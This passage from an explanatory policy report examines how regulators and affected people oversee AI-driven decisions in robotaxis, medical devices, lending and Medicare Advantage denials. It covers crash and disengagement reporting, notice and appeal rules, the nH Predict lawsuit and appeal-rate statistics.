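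NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. This saves paperwork, but a company's silence could now mean either that it had no reportable crashes or that it failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the agency for no longer requiring reports of partial-automation crashes whose only reportable outcome was a tow, and argues that it should have strengthened the programme instead.

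The order is also a poor tool for comparing companies. Robotaxi operators normally monitor every crash in their fleets, but a carmaker may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car. A carmaker whose cars send back more data will learn of more crashes, and could look less safe than one whose cars send back less. Companies do not have to report their fleet's total mileage, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

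Many oversight failures also fall outside the definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. By Waymo's account, its closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026 involved no collisions, so none would qualify. A robotaxi that merely blocked an ambulance would not qualify either. NHTSA can still investigate such events, but it has to learn about them in some other way.

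### California's disengagement reports

For years, California tried to measure human intervention more directly by requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements annually. These were occasions when the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists commonly used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

Such a ranking can rest on very few events. For 2019, Baidu, a Chinese technology company, reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles, and Waymo reported one per 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had 110 in about 1.45 million. With six events, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu's rate runs from about one disengagement per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000, so its lead could easily have been chance.

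Companies also differed in what they counted. Apple reported an average of about 1.1 miles per disengagement for all of 2018. During that year it began counting only what it called important disengagements, and on that basis it averaged about 2,000 miles. Its software may have improved in the meantime, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

Companies tested on different roads as well, so one that practised difficult junctions could look worse than one that repeated an easy route. A public ranking also gives a company a reason to discourage its test drivers from taking over, which is dangerous if they hesitate when the car makes a mistake. The measure makes little sense for a commercial robotaxi, which has no test driver.

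In 2025 California's DMV proposed replacing reports of disengagements with reports of more specific events, including system failures that affect driving, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The proposal led to regulations that the DMV adopted in 2026. An immobilised car is easier to define than a necessary takeover, and it directly affects the people stuck behind it. Hard braking is more ambiguous, because the car may be avoiding a child or reacting to a shadow. A regulator would have to examine some of the recordings to tell the difference.

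### Reports of harm from medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but not malfunctions. Individual doctors may choose whether to report.

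These rules work better for equipment failures, such as a broken pump, than for wrong predictions. If AI software misses a bleed on a head scan and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient's decline may look like the natural course of the illness. A hospital that discovers the error may still not consider it a malfunction, because no one expects the software to find every bleed. If the software gradually becomes less accurate after the hospital buys a new scanner, staff may notice only by comparing many cases.

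The reports that do arrive often contain too little detail. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 reports (25%) and could not tell in another 148 (34%). In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues assessed reports on devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and similarly found the existing system insufficient for judging whether these devices are safe and effective.

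A small number of reports does not prove that a device is safe. The FDA's database does not record how often hospitals use each device, so a reliable device in wide use may have more reports than a dangerous one that is rarely used. Much of the software that insurers use to judge whether care is necessary is not a medical device, so its errors do not belong in the database.

Reports would be more useful if they stated which version of the software was running, what it recommended, what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. Hospitals could also check a random sample of scans that the AI had marked as normal, as in blind re-review. This would reveal errors that nobody had reported.

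### Secrecy, unfair comparisons and paperwork

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or does not want to publicise. Researchers can compare companies, journalists can ask about an unexplained rise in the figures, and a city can decide where to allow robotaxis. Companies reply that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, mislead the public or take too much work.

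#### Trade secrets

NHTSA has rejected most claims of secrecy for crash reports, because police and public crash databases already make similar information widely available. A company may ask to keep only three things confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. In the narrative, the company must mark the words it wants to keep secret, and NHTSA can refuse.

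Those three fields are also the most likely to help an outsider understand why a crash happened. NHTSA still sees them, so it can investigate, but other researchers may be unable to check its conclusions. Some information should stay secret. If a bank published the exact amount above which a person checks a payment, fraudsters would stay just below it. The bank could give that figure to its supervisor in private and still publish its total fraud losses and the number of honest customers whose payments it blocked.

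A count of errors or interventions reveals much less about how a system works, so the seven driverless-car companies that refused to tell a senator how often their remote staff intervene would need a more specific argument than general secrecy. They could argue that rivals would learn how mature their software is, but the public also has an interest in knowing this.

#### Misleading comparisons

California's experience gives companies a better argument, because a raw count can make a careful company look bad and a target based on it can change people's behaviour for the worse. But the disengagement figures would have been less misleading if they had used a common definition and included the type of road and a margin of error. A regulator can also publish trends for each company without ranking the companies, since one that keeps its definition constant can at least be compared with its own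 past.

Even with better definitions, organisations still have an incentive to report less. If a hospital gets bad publicity for reporting more AI errors than its neighbours, its staff may stop looking for them. A regulator should therefore ask how many cases each hospital checked as well as how many errors it found. Otherwise, a hospital that checked no cases could appear to have a good result.

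#### The cost of reporting

Under its order on reporting vehicle crashes, NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking around two hours. That comes to 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. At the agency's figure of $126.29 an hour for labour, the total is about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company. Costs vary widely around this average because companies with more cars on the road generally have more crashes to report.

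FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes NHTSA's chief counsel as saying the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". Some of the process was unnecessary, such as having several companies report the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicate reports had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

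Cost is a weaker reason to stop requiring reports on whole categories of crash. At two hours each, 1,000 extra reports on partial-automation crashes that led only to a tow would cost the industry about $250,000. Whether they would be worth that depends on how often they reveal a defect that reports on more serious crashes do not. NHTSA received 14 public comments on extending the order, from industry, safety groups, state officials and others, and most of them expressly supported the extension. The current order runs until April 2028, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* describes a plan to make the reporting duty permanent.

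## Notices to customers and patients, and what appeals reveal

A company's reports can cover thousands of decisions, but a person affected by one decision may know something the company does not, such as their true salary or which treatments have already failed. They can get a mistake corrected only if they learn enough about it in time and can reach someone with the power to reverse the decision.

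Suppose that a US lender's AI misreads a payslip and rejects a loan application. Suppose also that an insurer in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, refuses to pay for a patient's stay in a rehabilitation facility. The table sets out what federal rules generally give the applicant and the patient.

| What the person needs to know | Refused borrower | Patient denied care |
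| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether AI was used | The lender need not disclose it | The insurer need not disclose it |
| The real reasons | The specific main reasons, in the notice or on request | The specific reason, in the notice |
| The data relied on | The credit score and the agency that supplied it, but not every figure the model used | The case file, on request |
| The deadline | 60 days to request reasons or a free credit report | 65 days from the date of the notice, but far less when a stay is about to end |
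| Who can reverse the decision | The lender, if it chooses to | A different reviewer at the insurer, then an independent one |

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require lenders to tell applicants when they use AI to assess creditworthiness. But applicants who know only that AI was involved won't know what, if anything, to correct.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, a US lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation's official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

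Choosing which reasons to report is hard even for a simple model that adds up points. Among other methods, the commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. In this invented example, the two comparisons give different reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
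| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Use of existing credit | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The first method identifies a short credit history as the main reason, while the second identifies heavy use of existing credit, which the applicant could reduce. In a complex model the factors also interact, so the lender must first estimate how much each one contributed, usually by changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes.

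In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give the specific reasons for a refusal. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not just tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if the real one is different. The bureau has since cut back its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025, so the circulars are a poor guide to how it will now enforce the law. However, the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not the circulars.

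Even an accurate reason may not reveal an error. If the AI misread a monthly salary of $4,200 as $2,400, the lender can truthfully write "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and the applicant may conclude that the lender is strict. The applicant would see the mistake at once if the notice included the $2,400 figure and the document it came from, but the lender does not have to include either. The applicant can dispute an error in a credit report with the credit agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. If the lender made the error, the applicant can complain or apply again but has no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

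### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

European law entitles applicants to more information. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which cited trade secrecy and declined to explain how the assessment worked.

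The court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

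For the borrower with the misread payslip, such an explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $3,000 instead of $2,400. This reveals the wrong figure, which a reason alone would not. But it works only if the bank chooses to vary income. An explanation based on a longer credit history would also be true, but it would leave the misreading hidden.

A company also can no longer withhold information simply by claiming that disclosure would expose a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs, case by case, the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in disclosure. The ruling complements the court's decision on SCHUFA, which brought many credit scores within the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

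### Hong Kong's proposals for banking agents

Banks in Hong Kong are already testing AI agents. In *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*, 卢 (2026) reports that more than 60% of the uses in the second round of a trial scheme run by the city's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), involved exploring agents. In November 2026, the HKMA announced a discussion paper on how banks should govern them, according to Now財經's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*.

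The paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new duties. It proposes that banks tell customers when they use agents, offer human help and review, keep oversight meaningful and make the agents' actions traceable. Some of this builds on guidance in which the HKMA (2024) advised banks to keep people in control of decisions during the early stages of customer-facing generative AI and, as Shen reported at the time, to let customers opt out. An HKMA official said in 2026 that the authority would never accept the excuse from a bank that a machine had caused a failure of controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

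Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (2026), a response to the paper by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, shows why a right to human review may not settle a dispute. An invented customer, Mei Lau, applies for a loan that requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. She earns HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a continuing contract for services. In one version, the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts. The notice names the excluded category, so Lau can explain the payments, and a reviewer who reads the bank statements and the contract withdraws the ground for refusal.

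In the other version the agent makes no mistake. The bank's policy excludes contracts that either side can end at less than 90 days' notice, and Lau's can be ended at 30. Lau accepts this but asks why none of the payment counts. The reviewer can check the sum but cannot explain or change the policy, and has to ask the people responsible for it. Thornhill recommends recording separately whether the bank has answered the objection, whether the original ground still stands and what the final decision is. Otherwise the bank might close the case as "calculation confirmed" without answering the customer's question. No bank has tested the proposal, so its cost and its effect on customers are unknown.

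### How many denials people appeal

Medicare Advantage has the best figures on what happens after a refusal, because insurers must report them to CMS. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the latest figures and finds that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

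People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the overturn rate of about four in five among appealed denials may overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are ill, confused or unaware that they can, which has the opposite effect.

The figures do set limits. About 472,000 denials went to appeal, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of them. Nobody knows what share of the other 3.6 million would have been reversed. If that share is r, the share of all denials that would be reversed on appeal is

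0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × r

| Share of unappealed denials that an appeal would have reversed (r) | Share of all denials | Number of denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9% | 0.4 million |
| 20% | 27% | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 54% | 2.2 million |
| 80.7%, the same as for actual appeals | 81% | 3.3 million |
| 100% | 98% | 4.0 million |

The data alone therefore allow anything from 9% to 98%. If people who appeal have stronger cases on average than those who don't, the top of the range falls to 81%, but the range is still too wide to be of much use. High error rates do occur. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that its software had made without human involvement, and found no fraud in 93% of them. But that system was exceptionally bad, so it is weak evidence about health insurers.

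A reversal also doesn't always mean the denial was a mistake, because the original request may only have lacked a document, as KFF notes. If missing documents explain half of the reversals, the minimum share of mistaken denials falls from 9% to under 5%. An insurer can also wrongly uphold its own denial, as the second Cigna doctor did with the vitamin D test.

Reversal rates are just as unreliable for comparing insurers. At Kaiser, people appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the time, the lowest success rate among the large insurers. If every denial had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 0.8% to 99%, so Kaiser's denials may be better or worse than a competitor's. In traditional Medicare, only 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022, but the services and procedures were different, so the lower rate does not show that its reviewers made fewer mistakes.

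A regulator could narrow the range with a small study. If independent doctors examined a random sample of 400 unappealed denials, the estimate of r would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. CMS would learn more from this sample than from another 100,000 appeals, because people who appeal are self-selected.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A disputed reversal rate is also prominent in the lawsuit over nH Predict. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, uses this tool to forecast how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off care.

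The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the share of all denials that would be reversed if appealed could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. The 90% figure also measures how often the company's refusals are reversed, not how accurate the tool's forecasts are. A forecast of 17 days might be a good average for similar patients and still be a bad reason to stop paying for one who is recovering slowly.

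The company replies that the tool makes no coverage decisions. Becker's report *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson who called it a guide to the care a patient may need and said that decisions follow CMS's criteria and the terms of the plan. The strength of this reply depends on how free staff were to depart from the forecast. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation in which the news outlet STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Applied to a single 20-day stay, that goal would leave staff less than five hours of discretion, which is hardly enough for them to treat the forecast as a guide.

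In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents had stated that clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions. According to DistilINFO, the judge also excused the plaintiffs from first completing the company's appeal process, which he considered effectively futile. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

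The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question. In August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court has also not decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. The documents may be more informative than the reversal rate, because they could show how often staff departed from the forecast and what happened when they did.

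A facility must normally warn these patients at least two days before their coverage ends. They have until noon on the day before it ends to request a fast review by an organisation independent of the insurer. Someone recovering from a stroke may therefore have about a day to understand the notice and act on it.

### After a robotaxi incident

Passengers and other road users usually have no decision to appeal, since nobody can reverse a collision. They can seek compensation and report what happened so that the company or a regulator can change the system. An injured cyclist in California can get a copy of the police report and complain to the DMV or NHTSA. A passenger can complain to the state's utilities commission, which licenses the taxi service.

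None of these routes necessarily gives the cyclist the evidence. The company holds the video, the software's record of what it detected and any exchange with remote staff. The cyclist cannot tell from the kerb whether the car failed to detect them or a remote worker told it to proceed, and may have to sue to find out. They would also be wise to ask the company early to preserve the recordings.

British law makes compensation less dependent on such evidence. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must generally pay the victim directly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim still has to show that the car caused the accident, but doesn't have to identify the line of code or employee responsible. This helps the victim but gives them less reason to find out what went wrong, so correcting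 the system depends on investigators.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Most laws on notices assume that people who receive an explanation can use it to spot an error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a similar assumption in experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model weighed each feature were worse than those who saw only its prediction at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

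The participants had no stake in the flats and no private knowledge of them. By contrast, a borrower who sees the wrong salary can object without understanding the model. The result is therefore a stronger argument against long explanations of a model's logic than against listing the facts it used.

Explanations can also make people feel better about a process without helping them to correct it. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about loan decisions, measuring only their perceptions. Explanations made the process seem better informed and a right to contest the decision made it seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either perception. To test its notices, a lender could put errors in fictitious applications, give volunteers the correct facts about their assigned applicant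 along with different versions of the notice, and count how many find the error.

### Can appeals replace prior review?

There is a good case for relying on appeals, as UK law now largely does for ordinary loans. People who don't appeal get a fast decision, and staff review only disputed cases. If people appeal 11.5% of refusals, a company can spend almost nine times as long on each appeal as it could on each refusal for the same money. Appeals also give the reviewer information the model did not have, which is what reviewers in the lending experiments most needed.

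Appeals correct only the errors that people contest. If wrongly refused patients appeal and succeed at the same rates as Medicare Advantage patients in general, appeals correct about 9% of wrongful refusals. If half of the harm is irreversible by the time an appeal succeeds, appeals undo less than 5% of the total harm. A reviewer who caught only 30% of the errors before refusals were issued would prevent far more. Appeals would correct more errors if people with strong cases were much more likely to use them. But even if every wrongly refused patient won on appeal, those who needed urgent treatment would have waited for it.

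Appeals also leave wrongful approvals untouched, because a borrower who gets an unaffordable loan rarely complains about it until later.

The main objection to relying on appeals is that they shift the work of finding errors from the company to the people least able to do it. The company has trained staff and the full file, and it saves money whenever somebody gives up. The patient may be in pain, may not read English well and may have a day to respond. If poorer or sicker people appeal less often, a system that relies on appeals will correct errors affecting better-off people first, and its appeal records will make errors affecting the others look rare.

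This objection is decisive where refusals are urgent or hard to undo, as with rehabilitation after a stroke. It is weaker for a credit card limit, where a mistake does little harm and the customer can phone the bank. It is also weaker when the company handles most of the appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers that uphold a denial must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. A lender could print the income figure it used beside a simple way to correct it, which would be much easier for the customer than writing a letter to argue against an algorithm.

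A successful appeal can also help people who never made one. Suppose a borrower's appeal shows that the lender's software misreads payslips from one employer, and the software has refused 200 people who work there. If only 11.5% of them appeal, the lender will hear from 23. The lender can find all 200 and reconsider their applications if it searches its logs after the first appeal.
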